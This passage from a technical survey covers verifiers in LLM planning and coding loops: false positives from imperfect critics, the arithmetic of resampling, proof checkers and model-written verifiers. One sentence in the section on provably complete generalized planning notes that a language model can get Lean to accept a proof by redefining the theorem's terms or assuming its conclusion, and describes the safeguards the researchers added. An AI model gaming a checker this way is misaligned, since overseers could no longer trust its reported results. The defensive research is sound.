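Stroebl and colleagues avoided this problem in their programming experiments. They used a benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to judge the programs that passed. Some of those programs failed the larger set, and weaker models produced these false positives at higher rates. The researchers point out that these failures would have gone undetected if the original tests had served as both verifier and benchmark. An equivalent experiment for TravelPlanner would need someone other than the critics' designers to judge the approved trips, preferably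 by trying to book them.

Stroebl and colleagues also divide verifiers into "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer, and "imperfect" ones, which sometimes do. They class the critics in Gundawar and colleagues' system as imperfect. Their entry misleadingly describes these critics as agents acting as judges, when they were ordinary scoring code. But the classification is fair if a correct plan means a trip that works in practice, whereas the critics are an oracle if it means a plan that satisfies TravelPlanner's rules.

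Kambhampati's group can reasonably reply that the guarantee was always relative to the critics. They state that the loop inherits its soundness from the hard critics, and they promise formal guarantees only "where possible". Their comparison with NASA's "no objection" certificates implies that a plan can pass every critic and still have a fault that none of them checks for. On this reading, "guaranteed correct" means that a plan satisfies every rule the critics enforce, and the claim is true as long as the critics work properly.

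Even a relative guarantee is useful. If an approved trip goes wrong and the critics and their data were accurate, the cause must be something they didn't check. The designer can then add a critic that will catch the same fault in every later plan. A language model planning alone provides no such guarantee. Still, "passed these 13 checks" would describe the TravelPlanner results more accurately than "guaranteed correct", which many readers will take to mean that the trip will work.

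The reply also leaves open who decides which critics are needed. In their first travel system, Kambhampati and colleagues had a language model list the kinds of critics required, with light human supervision. TravelPlanner already had a written set of constraints to compare with that list. Most users have no such set and would have to find omissions themselves.

### Proof and the statement being proved

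Stroebl and colleagues classify proof checkers as oracles because they never accept an invalid proof. Yin argues that part of the answer still goes unchecked. A proof checker verifies the reasoning that establishes a statement, but it does not test whether that is the right statement to prove.

Yin's main example is Safe, a system that checks mathematical reasoning one step at a time with Lean 4, a proof assistant. A language model writes each step as a formal statement, and Lean checks the proof. If the model misstates the step or leaves out a case, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The glass block example from the first section shows the same problem in planning. A proof can show that the four-step plan puts the heavy block A on B, but not that the user wanted this plan, which would crush B.

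In ordinary program verification, as Yin describes it, a person writes the specification and a verifier tests the program against it. A language model may write both. Yin therefore classifies verification schemes by the source of the specification and by what a pass guarantees. At level 0, the model vouches for its own answer. Level 1 uses rules derived from the text of the problem, and level 2 uses independent evidence such as known answers or measurements. At levels 3 and 4, a formal system can also establish that no answer is missing, first for one property and then for a whole domain. Level 5 would do this for every property, which Yin argues is impossible. (Yin abbreviates these "Verification Autonomy Levels" to VAL, but they have nothing to do with the plan validator.)

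Completeness can also mean that no answer is missing. In one of Yin's examples, a problem has two solutions, 0 and 2, and the system proposes only 2. Substituting 2 into the problem confirms that it works but can't reveal the missing 0. To find the omission, the verifier has to compare the proposed answer with the full set of solutions. Someone who needs only one workable trip can ignore missing alternatives. In the meeting task, however, checking that every proposed meeting is feasible doesn't establish that the traveller couldn't meet anyone else.

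Yin's experiments add little support to the argument. On 20 mathematical problems, the system with the verifier solved 16, 15 and 13 in three runs, while the language model alone solved all 20 each time. Yin attributes the difference mainly to the way the model broke the problems down. The test was small and used one family of models, and the verifier couldn't have improved on the model's perfect score. The point about statements follows from what a proof checker does, so it doesn't depend on these results.

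The argument applies more strongly when a language model writes the rules as well as the plan. In the scheduling study, people had written the benchmarks' rules before the loop ran, so the model could not write rules to suit its own plans.

Checking only the statement by hand can still save a lot of work. A theorem may take one line to state and a hundred pages to prove, so a person who reads the statement carefully can leave the proof to the checker. The Blocksworld domain file has only four actions, and someone who has reviewed them once doesn't need to review every plan. A statement for travel planning would be far longer, and because of the qualification problem, nobody could be sure it was complete.

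Software can at least show what it has not checked. Yin describes a program that checks image files before printing and returns pass, warn, fail or skip for each property. A warning sends the file to a person, and the program never counts a skipped property as a pass. A travel planner built this way could release an itinerary marked "visa: not checked".

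## Resampling against a verifier that misses errors

When critics miss some errors, extra attempts raise the chance that they eventually accept a plan, but not the chance that an accepted plan is correct. When a system handles both easy and hard problems, the plans that took many attempts to pass are the least likely to be correct.

### More attempts, same accuracy

Suppose a generator makes independent attempts at one problem and the system returns the first plan that the verifier accepts. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and $q$ the probability that it is wrong but the verifier accepts it anyway. The verifier therefore rejects an attempt with probability $1-p-q$. (The acceptance probability written as $q_t$ in the account of the loop is $p+q$ here.)

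To return a correct plan on attempt $t$, the system needs $t-1$ rejections followed by a correct plan that passes, which has probability $(1-p-q)^{t-1}p$. Adding these up over the first $k$ attempts gives

$$P(\text{correct plan within } k \text{ attempts}) = \frac{p}{p+q}\left[1-(1-p-q)^k\right].$$

For a wrong plan, the formula is the same with $q$ in the numerator. The part in square brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts any plan at all. Dividing the formula for a correct plan by this probability gives the accuracy among accepted plans, $p/(p+q)$, which doesn't depend on $k$.

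With $p=0.2$ and $q=0.05$, the accuracy is 80% whatever the budget:

| Attempts allowed | Any plan accepted | Correct plan returned | Wrong plan returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 58% | 46% | 12% |
| 10 | 94% | 75% | 19% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 20% |

The verifier in this example is fairly good. Assuming it accepts every correct plan, it rejects 15 of every 16 wrong ones. One in five accepted plans is still wrong because the generator writes four wrong plans for every correct one.

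A false positive also ends the search. If the verifier missed no errors ($q=0$), the system would find a correct plan within ten attempts 89% of the time instead of 75%. It would take five attempts on average to accept a plan, compared with four for the verifier that misses errors, so a loop may finish quickly just because its verifier accepts incorrect plans.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the same formula for a system that makes all $k$ attempts first and then picks an accepted answer at random. Generating more answers after the verifier accepts one therefore doesn't help unless there is some way to tell the accepted answers apart.

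If a verifier gives a score, its designers can raise the pass mark. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *ROC-n-reroll* that a stricter pass mark typically lowers $q$ by a larger factor than $p$, so accepted answers are more accurate but take more attempts to find. They also prove that results with a small budget don't determine results with a large one. Two verifiers can do equally well at first and then diverge, because results under a strict pass mark depend on how the verifier ranks the few highest-scoring answers. A program like VAL has no pass mark to raise, so its users have to add a check or improve the specification to lower $q$.

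Calling a verifier again doesn't help if it always gives the same verdict. Repeated calls to language-model judges can help, but only when the judges make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed verdicts from eight such judges, drawing one at random for each call. On a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers, compared with 50.7% for a single call. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same vote cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 candidate answers per question, it raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

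The formula assumes independent attempts, but in an LLM-Modulo loop each backprompt changes the next plan, so both $p$ and $q$ can vary from round to round. Suppose a planned trip is over budget and also requires a visa that the traveller can't get, but no critic checks visas. The budget critic rejects the plan, the model finds a cheaper hotel, and the new plan passes. The feedback has replaced a wrong plan that the critics reject with a wrong plan that they accept. Feedback can therefore raise $q$ as well as $p$, and accuracy may rise or fall.

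### Easy and hard problems

A larger budget doesn't change accuracy on a single problem, but it can lower accuracy across many problems. For example, an easy problem might have $p=0.9$ and $q=0$, and a hard one $p=0.01$ and $q=0.09$. However many attempts the system makes, accepted answers are always right on the easy problem and right 10% of the time on the hard one.

On the first attempt, the verifier accepts an answer to the easy problem with probability 0.9 and to the hard one with probability 0.1. The accuracy among accepted answers is

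$$\frac{0.9+0.01}{0.9+0.1}=91\%.$$

By the third attempt, the system has almost certainly finished the easy problem, so nearly all new acceptances come from the hard one.

| Attempt | Accuracy of answers accepted on this attempt | Accuracy of all answers accepted so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 55% | 86% |
| 3 | 19% | 81% |
| 5 | 10% | 74% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| Unlimited | 10% | 55% |

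With no limit on attempts, the system answers both problems. It always gets the easy one right and gets the hard one right a tenth of the time, for an average of 55%. Removing a two-attempt limit therefore raises the share of problems answered correctly from about 50% to 55%, but raises the share answered wrongly from 9% to 45%.

Real problems vary in difficulty about this much. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer 96% of the time. The figure calculated from the success rates on individual problems is only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

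In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the accuracy of accepted solutions falls when the first acceptance comes later. They had Qwen3-8B, another small model, write up to eight solutions to each problem in a set of mathematics problems, and a program accepted those with the right final answer. They grouped the problems by which attempt was accepted first, and three mathematicians with doctorates graded 100 accepted solutions from each group. The graders judged 28% of the solutions wrong where the first acceptance came on the first or second attempt, 35% where it came on the third or fourth, and 49% where it came between the fifth and the eighth.

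The program had already matched the final answers, so most of these errors were presumably faulty reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Many of them would not matter to someone who needs only the answer. Two language models graded larger samples from the same groups and found the same trend but far fewer errors. In the last group, they rejected 24% and 13% of the accepted solutions. A team that estimated $q$ with a language model instead of human graders could therefore make its verifier look much better than it is.

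### When no answer is better

Whether a wrong plan is worth risking depends on what it would cost. Let a correct plan bring a benefit $B$, a wrong plan that passes do damage $C$, and no plan count as zero. One attempt is then worth $pB-qC$ on average, so answering beats abstaining when

$$pB > qC.$$

Equivalently, the accuracy among accepted plans must exceed $C/(B+C)$. It must be above 50% if a wrong plan does as much harm as a correct one does good, and above 80% if a wrong plan does four times as much harm. In the example with $p=0.2$ and $q=0.05$, the accuracy is exactly 80%, so with four times the harm the system would gain nothing on average by answering.

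The idea of declining doubtful cases goes back at least to Chow's reject rule of 1970, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) cites. Under that rule, the best way to choose which cases to answer is to rank them by the probability that the answer is right.

For a single kind of problem, the average value of $k$ attempts is a positive multiple of $pB-qC$, so its sign is the same for every $k$. Ignoring the resources that attempts use, it is therefore best either to make no attempts or to set no limit on them. A limit in between makes sense when problems differ and the system can't tell in advance which are hard, because each rejection makes it more likely that the current problem is hard.

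In the example with one easy and one hard problem, if an error does as much harm as a success does good, a second attempt is worthwhile because answers accepted on it are right 55% of the time. A third is not, because that figure drops to 19%. If an error does four times as much harm as a success does good, the system should stop after one attempt. If it does eleven times as much, the system should not answer at all, because it would need an accuracy of about 92% and even the first attempt falls short of that.

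### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured these effects in programming, where it is easy to build a verifier with known gaps. They used the original tests of MBPP and of HumanEval, a similar set of short Python tasks, as the verifier, and the extended tests to judge whether a program was actually correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

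One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, an early code-writing model, wrote a function that also converts every number to an integer, so 2.5 would become 2. It passed the original tests because they contained only integers. The extended tests included fractions and exposed the error. Other false positives mishandled an empty input or ran too slowly on a large one.

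Weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often, which limits how much these models can gain from repeated attempts. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weaker model's accepted programs are, no number of attempts will let the weaker model catch up. Several models' accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

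Iyengar's analysis of the same data measures something different from Stroebl and colleagues' comparison, which is why the two seem to conflict. Iyengar's figures are the share of wrong programs that pass the original HumanEval tests, which was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues compare the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model writes few wrong programs, but those it writes are harder to catch.

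Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one is right 90% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program. Applied unchanged, Iyengar's two rates give $q=0.9\times0.015=0.0135$ for the weak model and $q=0.1\times0.31=0.031$ for the strong one. About 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. The strong model is still the better choice, but a team that switches to it can't assume that the tests will still catch the same share of errors.

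To find the best limit on the number of attempts, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a reward of 1 and each false positive a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. If no program passed, the reward was zero. They then calculated the average reward for every limit up to 200 attempts, using 1,000 random orderings of the programs and subtracting nothing for computation. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

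The cause was the mixture of easy and hard tasks. Llama 3.1 8B solved some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever, and the researchers fitted a simple model to its results. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a success rate of 87% per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones. With these figures, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, one accepted on the second 58%, and one accepted on the third 42%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, two attempts are best. If it does ten times as much harm, even programs accepted on the first attempt aren't reliable enough to use.

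The decline was steeper for some models than for others. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false positives rose sharply with the number of attempts. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, so their best limits on attempts were much higher when errors did little harm. The researchers could not explain the difference.

The limit of five attempts doesn't transfer directly to planning. The study covered short programs with human-written tests, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The system retried without feedback, whereas backprompts can change $p$ and $q$. The researchers removed tasks on which the original tests had rejected programs that passed the extended ones, so their verifier had no false negatives. The ceiling itself follows from the arithmetic and applies to any independent attempts with a constant $q$ above zero. Its height for a travel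 planner depends on how often that planner's critics approve bad trips.

### When the verifier rejects correct plans

False negatives do less damage than false positives when the verifier is otherwise sound. If $q=0$, every accepted plan is correct, even if the verifier rejects many correct ones. Suppose such a verifier rejects half of the correct plans at random, so that $p$ falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The average number of attempts rises from five to ten, and the number needed for a 90% chance of success rises from 11 to 22.

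More attempts can't help if the verifier rejects every correct plan the generator can write. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but doubt that it arises in practice. A narrow rule could cause it, though. Natural Plan's original calendar evaluator accepted only one stored meeting time, so it would reject every correct plan from a model that never proposed that time.

When the verifier also has false positives, false negatives reduce accuracy. With $q=0.05$, halving $p$ from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the accuracy among accepted plans from 80% to 67%, because the verifier rejects more correct plans while still accepting the same number of wrong ones.

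False negatives also matter when the budget is small. Iyengar examined an agent that repairs bugs in real software projects, with a language model judging each repair. With one attempt per bug, the agent resolved 32.5% of the bugs without the judge, but 25.1% when the system discarded repairs that the judge scored below 0.5. The best policy used no judge for one attempt, a lenient pass mark for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Wrong repairs and missing repairs both count as unresolved, so these percentages don't reflect any benefit from blocking harmful changes.

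### How many rounds to expect

The average of $1/(p+q)$ attempts applies to a system with one check. *The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) extends the calculation to a language model whose work must pass four stages in order. The model writes a program, the program must compile, the system finds facts that stay true throughout each loop in the code, and a solver tries to prove the program correct.

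At every stage, an attempt succeeds with the same probability $\delta$. If it fails, the system repeats that stage. The average wait at one stage is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} t(1-\delta)^{t-1}\delta = \frac{1}{\delta},$$

so the average for all four is $4/\delta$. This comes to 13.3 rounds when $\delta=0.3$, 8 when $\delta=0.5$ and 5 when $\delta=0.8$. If the stages have different success rates and $\delta$ is the lowest, $4/\delta$ is an upper bound on the average.

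Another part of the paper gives the average as $4/\delta-3$. The theorem counts each stage passed as a separate round, so even a perfect model needs four rounds. The smaller figure would be right if a successful attempt moved on to the next stage within the same round, which is closer to how critics work when they examine a finished plan one after another.

The average number of rounds is not a safe time limit, because many runs take longer. With $\delta=0.5$, the theorem gives an average of 8 rounds, but about 17% of runs would be unfinished after ten. With $\delta=0.3$, 65% would be unfinished after ten rounds and 11% after twenty. The paper's formula for the chance of a very long run shrinks too quickly as the number of rounds grows. It omits a factor that grows roughly as the cube of the number of rounds, because a long run can divide its failures among the four stages in many ways.

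The result assumes that the success rate never changes, so a model that has failed fifteen times is as likely to succeed on the next attempt as on the first. It also assumes that progress is permanent, so a change that satisfies the solver can't stop the program from compiling. Neither assumption holds reliably in the planning loops, where GPT-4 sometimes repeated rejected actions and fixing one fault can cause another.

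Here too, variation between problems matters, because using an average $\delta$ can underestimate the number of rounds needed. The paper takes typical values of $\delta$ from published success rates, such as the 47.9% of theorems that a system called Baldur proved in one attempt, but some of those theorems may be far harder than others. If half of a set of problems have $\delta=0.9$ and half have $\delta=0.1$, the average $\delta$ is 0.5, which gives an estimate of 8 rounds. The true average is about 22 rounds, because the hard problems take 40 each. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the average is infinite.

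Dantas and colleagues report 90,000 trials whose averages all came within 1% of $4/\delta$. These trials drew random waiting times from the same mathematical model, without running a language model or a verifier, so they confirm the calculation but don't test its assumptions. The paper leaves experiments with real language models to future work.

The theorem also guarantees that the process eventually reaches a state called "Verified", which means only that the final check has accepted the program. In the earlier notation, a loop with $p=0$ and $q=0.05$ has the same kind of guarantee, but the answer it accepts is always wrong and arrives after 20 attempts on average.

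## Writing verifiers with a language model's help

With a given generator, the only way to let fewer wrong plans through is to check more requirements or check them more accurately, and someone has to write those checks. Benchmarks supplied them in most of the experiments so far. A travel company has no such code, and writing it takes both programming skill and knowledge of the business. A language model can write much of it. Because this needs to be done only once per domain, people have time to review the result, which they would hardly have if a model judged or translated every plan.

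Researchers have tried this with several kinds of starting material:

| The model receives | It writes | People supply | Still unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions of actions | A PDDL domain file | Corrections | Errors that reviewers overlook |
| A critic's purpose and the plan format | The critic's code | The list of critics | Requirements with no critic |
| A policy document | A verifier for each rule | A review of the rules | Rules missing from the document |
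| Outputs labelled right or wrong | A few Python checks | The labels | Mistakes absent from the examples |
| A faulty specification and a diagnosis | A corrected specification | The diagnostic program | Omissions that cause no error |
| A PDDL domain and a definition of valid problems | A planning program and a proof | The domain and the definition | Whether both fit the real task |

### A domain file that experts correct

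Kambhampati's group wanted an expert and a language model to write each domain's description together. An experiment in May 2023 by Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, reported in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, provided evidence that this could work. They gave GPT-4 an outline of a domain, a short description of each action and two worked examples from Blocksworld. GPT-4 wrote the actions in PDDL one at a time. It also had to invent the predicates, the kinds of facts a domain uses, and explain each in English.

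Every new predicate went onto a list that GPT-4 could reuse. After GPT-4 had written the last action, the researchers ran the process again with the full list, because an earlier action may need a predicate that was created later. For example, GPT-4 might not create a predicate for a cupboard being shut until it writes the action that opens one.

Graduate students who knew PDDL then marked every correction the files needed. The household domain describes a one-armed robot, and Tyreworld is about changing a car's wheels.

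| Domain | Actions | Parameters and facts in the corrected file | GPT-4's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household | 22 | 271 | 53 |
| Logistics | 6 | 54 | 2 |
| Tyreworld | 13 | 108 | 4 |

The household file needed about one correction for every five parameters and facts, compared with one for every 27 in Logistics and Tyreworld combined. Those two domains come from planning competitions, so GPT-4 may have seen their PDDL files in training, and the household figure is probably the better guide to a new domain. GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors across the three domains.

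Only three of GPT-4's 59 errors were syntax errors, which a PDDL validator can detect. The other 56 were factual errors, such as missing preconditions and effects. In the action for picking up an object, GPT-4 omitted the precondition that nothing be stacked on top, although its list of predicates already included one for stacking. With that action in the domain file, VAL would accept a plan to take a plate from the bottom of a pile.

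The reviewers could make their corrections in English because GPT-4 translated the PDDL for them and turned their comments into changes to the file. One comment, for example, said that nobody can pick up food once it has been mashed. Fixing the 56 factual errors took 59 comments, partly because GPT-4 twice introduced a new error. GPT-4 could carry out corrections, but a user without the students' training might not have noticed what needed correcting.

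Guan and colleagues then tried the corrected files on 48 tasks. With up to eight rounds of feedback from VAL, GPT-4's success rate rose from 15% to 48% on household tasks and from 0% to 33% on Logistics. Fast Downward, using the same files, solved 95% of the household tasks and 100% of the Logistics tasks. It failed only where GPT-4 had mistranslated the user's goal into PDDL. This error would also make a verifier check plans against the wrong goal, and reviewing the domain file once can't prevent it, because the goal changes with every request.

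Some household requests also specified an order, such as bringing a fork before a plate. The predicates could not express this order, so VAL would not have detected a plan that violated it. All of GPT-4's plans respected the order, though many failed for other reasons.

### Code from a critic's purpose or a policy

For their scheduling study, Gundawar and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to write critics as ordinary code. Each prompt stated what the critic should check, listed the functions for searching the database and described the plan's JSON format. After minor fixes to syntax and function calls, the generated critics worked as well as the benchmarks' own. The main experiments didn't test these generated critics.

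GPT-4-Turbo only had to turn each given rule into code, which is easier than working out which rules a trip needs.

Many organisations already have a policy that lists rules for their staff. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) turns such a policy into verifiers before an agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.7 receives the policy, a description of the task and a list of the software tools the agent can use. It writes a verifier for each rule and a map of which verifiers to run before which actions. Generating the verifiers for a telecom company's policy cost about $2.

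A verifier written this way can go wrong at two points. The model may misinterpret the rule, or its code may fail to implement its interpretation. A variant of the system separates these errors using the proof assistant Lean. Take a shop's rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card. The model writes a formal statement of the rule, a program that checks a refund $r$, and a proof that for every $r$

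$$\text{check}(r)=\text{true} \iff \text{Rule}(r).$$

The left-to-right direction means that the verifier is sound for the rule, and the right-to-left direction means that it is complete. If Lean rejects the proof, the model tries again. Once Lean accepts a proof, people don't need to read the code, only compare the formal statement with the policy. If the model left gift cards out of the statement, Lean would still accept a proof that the program enforces the narrower rule, so the reviewer would have to notice the omission.

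A reviewer compared all 20 rules in the telecom policy with their formal versions and found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but the sample is small: a model that gets one rule in seven wrong on average would still get all 20 right about 5% of the time.

Rules missing from the policy did more damage. The telecom policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark that tests agents on customer-service tasks, let an agent add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. Even an accurate translation of the policy would have left such gaps in the verifiers. Bhat and colleagues found them by running an agent on ten training tasks and reading the records. They corrected only the policy, not the code, and generated the verifiers again, which raised the agent's success rate on separate test tasks from 42% to 71%.

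A policy defines what an agent may do, but not what a particular customer has asked for. The system therefore uses a small language model to list the actions each request requires, and another verifier checks that the agent has completed them. The list is new for every request, so it doesn't get the one-off review that the policy's rules get.

Vague rules cause a different problem. One rule in AgentSafetyBench, another test of agents, forbids using a tool before obtaining the necessary information. A program needs a definition of "necessary", and the generated verifiers were so strict that they blocked some legitimate actions. Lean can't resolve this, because the difficulty is deciding what the rule means.

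### Checks learned from labelled mistakes

When nobody has written the rules down, a program can try to infer them from examples. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with a language model's outputs, each labelled right or wrong. Another model writes several small sets of Python checks, and a search program tries to improve them.

The program first scores how well each set separates right outputs from wrong ones. Precision $P$ is the share of accepted outputs that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of right outputs that the set accepts. The $F_1$ score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. To choose which set to work on next, the program calculates

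$$F_1 + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log(1+T)}{1+t}} - \beta m + \gamma b.$$

Here $T$ is the number of choices made so far, $t$ is the number of times the program has already chosen this set, and $m$ is the number of checks in it. $b$ is 1 if the set correctly judges more than half of the right outputs and more than half of the wrong ones, and 0 otherwise. The formula favours accurate, short and less explored sets, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control the balance.

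The language model then receives some of the chosen set's false positives and false negatives, identifies loopholes and excessive restrictions, and writes up to three revised sets. After 20 rounds, the program returns the best set it found. In the experiments, that set contained one to six checks.

ComplexFuncBench is the closest of the four benchmarks to planning, because the model has to make a series of correct requests to other software. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka used outputs from GPT-4.1 in the search, then applied the same checks to outputs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

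| $F_1$ on ComplexFuncBench, by model writing the checks | GPT-4.1 outputs, before → after search | Gemini outputs, before → after search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 30.1 → 85.1 | 49.7 → 49.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.7 → 62.4 | 49.7 → 46.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 → 96.4 | 23.7 → 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 47.9 → 84.9 | 49.7 → 55.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.7 → 54.0 | 49.7 → 49.7 |

The scores on GPT-4.1's outputs appear to come from the same labelled examples that guided the search, so they probably overstate how well the checks work. The second column, which gives scores on Gemini's outputs, is a better test, although it uses the same problems. Before the search, four of the five sets scored exactly 49.7 on Gemini's outputs, which would happen if each set gave every output the same verdict. GPT-5.4's set still scored 49.7 after the search, so its checks seem to have been fitted to patterns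 in GPT-4.1's outputs more than to the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks transferred much better, and on the other three benchmarks most sets also improved on Gemini's outputs.

An $F_1$ score also weights wrong acceptances and wrong rejections more evenly than a planning system should. If a set of verifiers accepts 90% of right outputs, and 80% of the outputs it accepts are right, it scores about 85, but in a loop one accepted plan in five could be wrong.

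The labels came from the benchmarks' evaluators, so these tasks already had verifiers. The method would be more useful where people recognise failures only afterwards. A travel agency could label past itineraries by whether the trip went smoothly, and the search might find a requirement that nobody had written down, but only if at least one trip in the records broke it.

### Repairing a specification that runs but is wrong

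A solver's error messages help a model fix a specification until it runs, but a specification can run without errors and still leave out much of the problem. Having a language model reread the specification for remaining mistakes can do more harm than good.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested such self-review with four models on five benchmarks in logic, constraint programming and planning. Self-review damaged 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%), more than it repaired. GPT-4 had the same weakness when it criticised correct graph colourings.

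In their alternative, DRAGO, an ordinary program finds the faults and the language model only rewrites the specification. The program checks that the specification uses its own terms consistently, compares it with details in the problem text, such as the number of objects, and runs extra tests with a solver. One test for PDDL ignores delete effects, so a fact stays true once an action has made it true. If the goal can't be reached even then, no plan can achieve it under the specification as written.

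If the task file for the three blocks omits "hand empty" from the initial state, the hand can't pick up or unstack anything, and it has nothing to put down, so the test shows that A can never reach B. But if the user also wanted B on C and the file leaves that out of the goal, the file still describes a sensible problem that a planner can solve, and the test doesn't reveal the omission. Vaccarino and colleagues name omissions of this kind as the method's main blind spot.

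DRAGO keeps a rewritten specification only if it runs and the program finds fewer faults in it than before. It needs this test because the diagnosis raises many false alarms. On the logic problems, the diagnosis flagged 95.3% of the wrong specifications from two Claude models but also 42.6% of the correct ones. The test then rejected 94.6% of the rewrites that would have ruined a correct specification. Across all five benchmarks, with the test in place, rewrites ruined 110 of 8,528 correct specifications (1.3%), and accuracy was 12.9 percentage points higher than with the first drafts.

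The gains in planning were smaller. On a sample of 300 PDDL problems, 79.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's first drafts were correct. Self-review reduced this to 70.3%, while DRAGO raised it to 80.3%. Sonnet had almost no room to improve, because 58 of the 300 problem texts contradicted the benchmark's reference files. The researchers traced this to two faults in the software that produced the texts. Gemma 4 31B, a weaker model, improved from 61.2% to 69.4%.

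Another way to find errors is to have a model describe the same problem twice and compare the versions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, do this for optimisation problems, where models often write both a mathematical description and the code to solve it. Suppose the mathematics limits a trip's total cost to $1,400, but the code limits flights to $1,400 and lodging to $1,400 separately. A solver searches for a trip that one version allows and the other forbids, and might find one with $750 flights and a $750 room. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of trips that the two versions allow, they agree when

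$$F_A \setminus F_B = \varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad F_B \setminus F_A = \varnothing.$$

The solver also checks that both versions rank the allowed trips in the same order. These comparisons are exact, but they cover only linear constraints and objectives. A verifier that relied on a language model's judgement wrongly rejected 58% of the pairs that the solver had proved equivalent.

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 18,204 outputs from six Qwen2.5 models. The share in which the mathematics and code matched rose from 43.2% to 88.2%. The share that matched and also gave the right answer rose only from 25.2% to 40.2%, so more than half of the matching pairs were still wrong. Much of the agreement came from copying. When one version was missing or different, the system could rebuild it from the other, and the copy contained any mistake in the original.

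ORSMT can catch a requirement missing from both versions if it also has a formal version of that requirement, translated from the problem text. It leaves any untranslated requirement undecided.

### A proof that covers every problem in a domain

VAL checks one plan at a time. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (Stein, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead proves that a program will produce a correct plan for every valid problem in a domain. In the Spanner domain, for example, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, where he has to tighten some nuts. Spanners lie along the path, and each works only once. A program that picks up every spanner on the way will always succeed if there are enough spanners.

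People supply the PDDL domain and define in Lean which problems count as valid. For Spanner, the definition requires at least as many spanners as nuts and a path that never loops. People also supply facts that remain true throughout any plan, such as that every nut is either loose or tightened. Conventional software translates the PDDL into Lean, which avoids the errors that a language model might make. GPT-5.6 Sol then writes a planning program called "solve", following an outline that the researchers have checked, and tries to prove that

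$$\forall I:\ \text{Valid}(I) \Rightarrow \text{solve}(I)\ \text{is a valid plan for } I.$$

Before the proof begins, VAL checks the program's plans for six small problems. A language model can get Lean to accept a proof by redefining the terms in the theorem or assuming what it should prove. To prevent this, the system rejects code that changes Lean's notation, requires a proof of the exact theorem, allows only Lean's standard axioms and rechecks the finished proof from scratch.

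GPT-5.6 Sol wrote accepted proofs for 12 of 13 domains, including Blocksworld and Logistics. For each of these, the program and proof took between 9 and 54 minutes in total. It wrote seven of the proofs whole and had to build the other five from separately checked pieces. It did not produce an accepted proof for Transport, although its program for that domain solved every test problem the researchers tried.

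Unlike an LLM-Modulo loop, the proven program always finds a plan for a valid problem. This requires a single strategy that works for every problem in the domain, which holiday planning probably doesn't have.

The definition of valid problems can be too broad or too narrow. If it doesn't require enough spanners, some of the problems it counts as valid have no solution, so the theorem can't be proved, which reveals the mistake. A definition that is too narrow makes the proof easier. If its conditions contradict each other, no problem is valid and the theorem is true of any program. Lean would accept that proof, so it is worth confirming that some real problems satisfy the definition.

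### When the plan and the check share a mistake

A model that writes both the plan and the check may make the same mistake in both. GPT-5, for instance, counted a day of travel only towards the stay in the departure city, whereas Natural Plan counts it towards both cities. If GPT-5 had also written the critic that checks lengths of stay, the critic would probably have approved incorrect trips. It might also have rejected correct trips and sent the generator feedback that made them wrong.

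Asking the same model again is unlikely to expose such a mistake. Vaccarino and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalise each of 500 logic problems three times. The model was wrong on about 23% of the problems, but its three answers differed on only seven. Checks written by one model could therefore all contain the same mistake, and a majority vote among them would not catch it.

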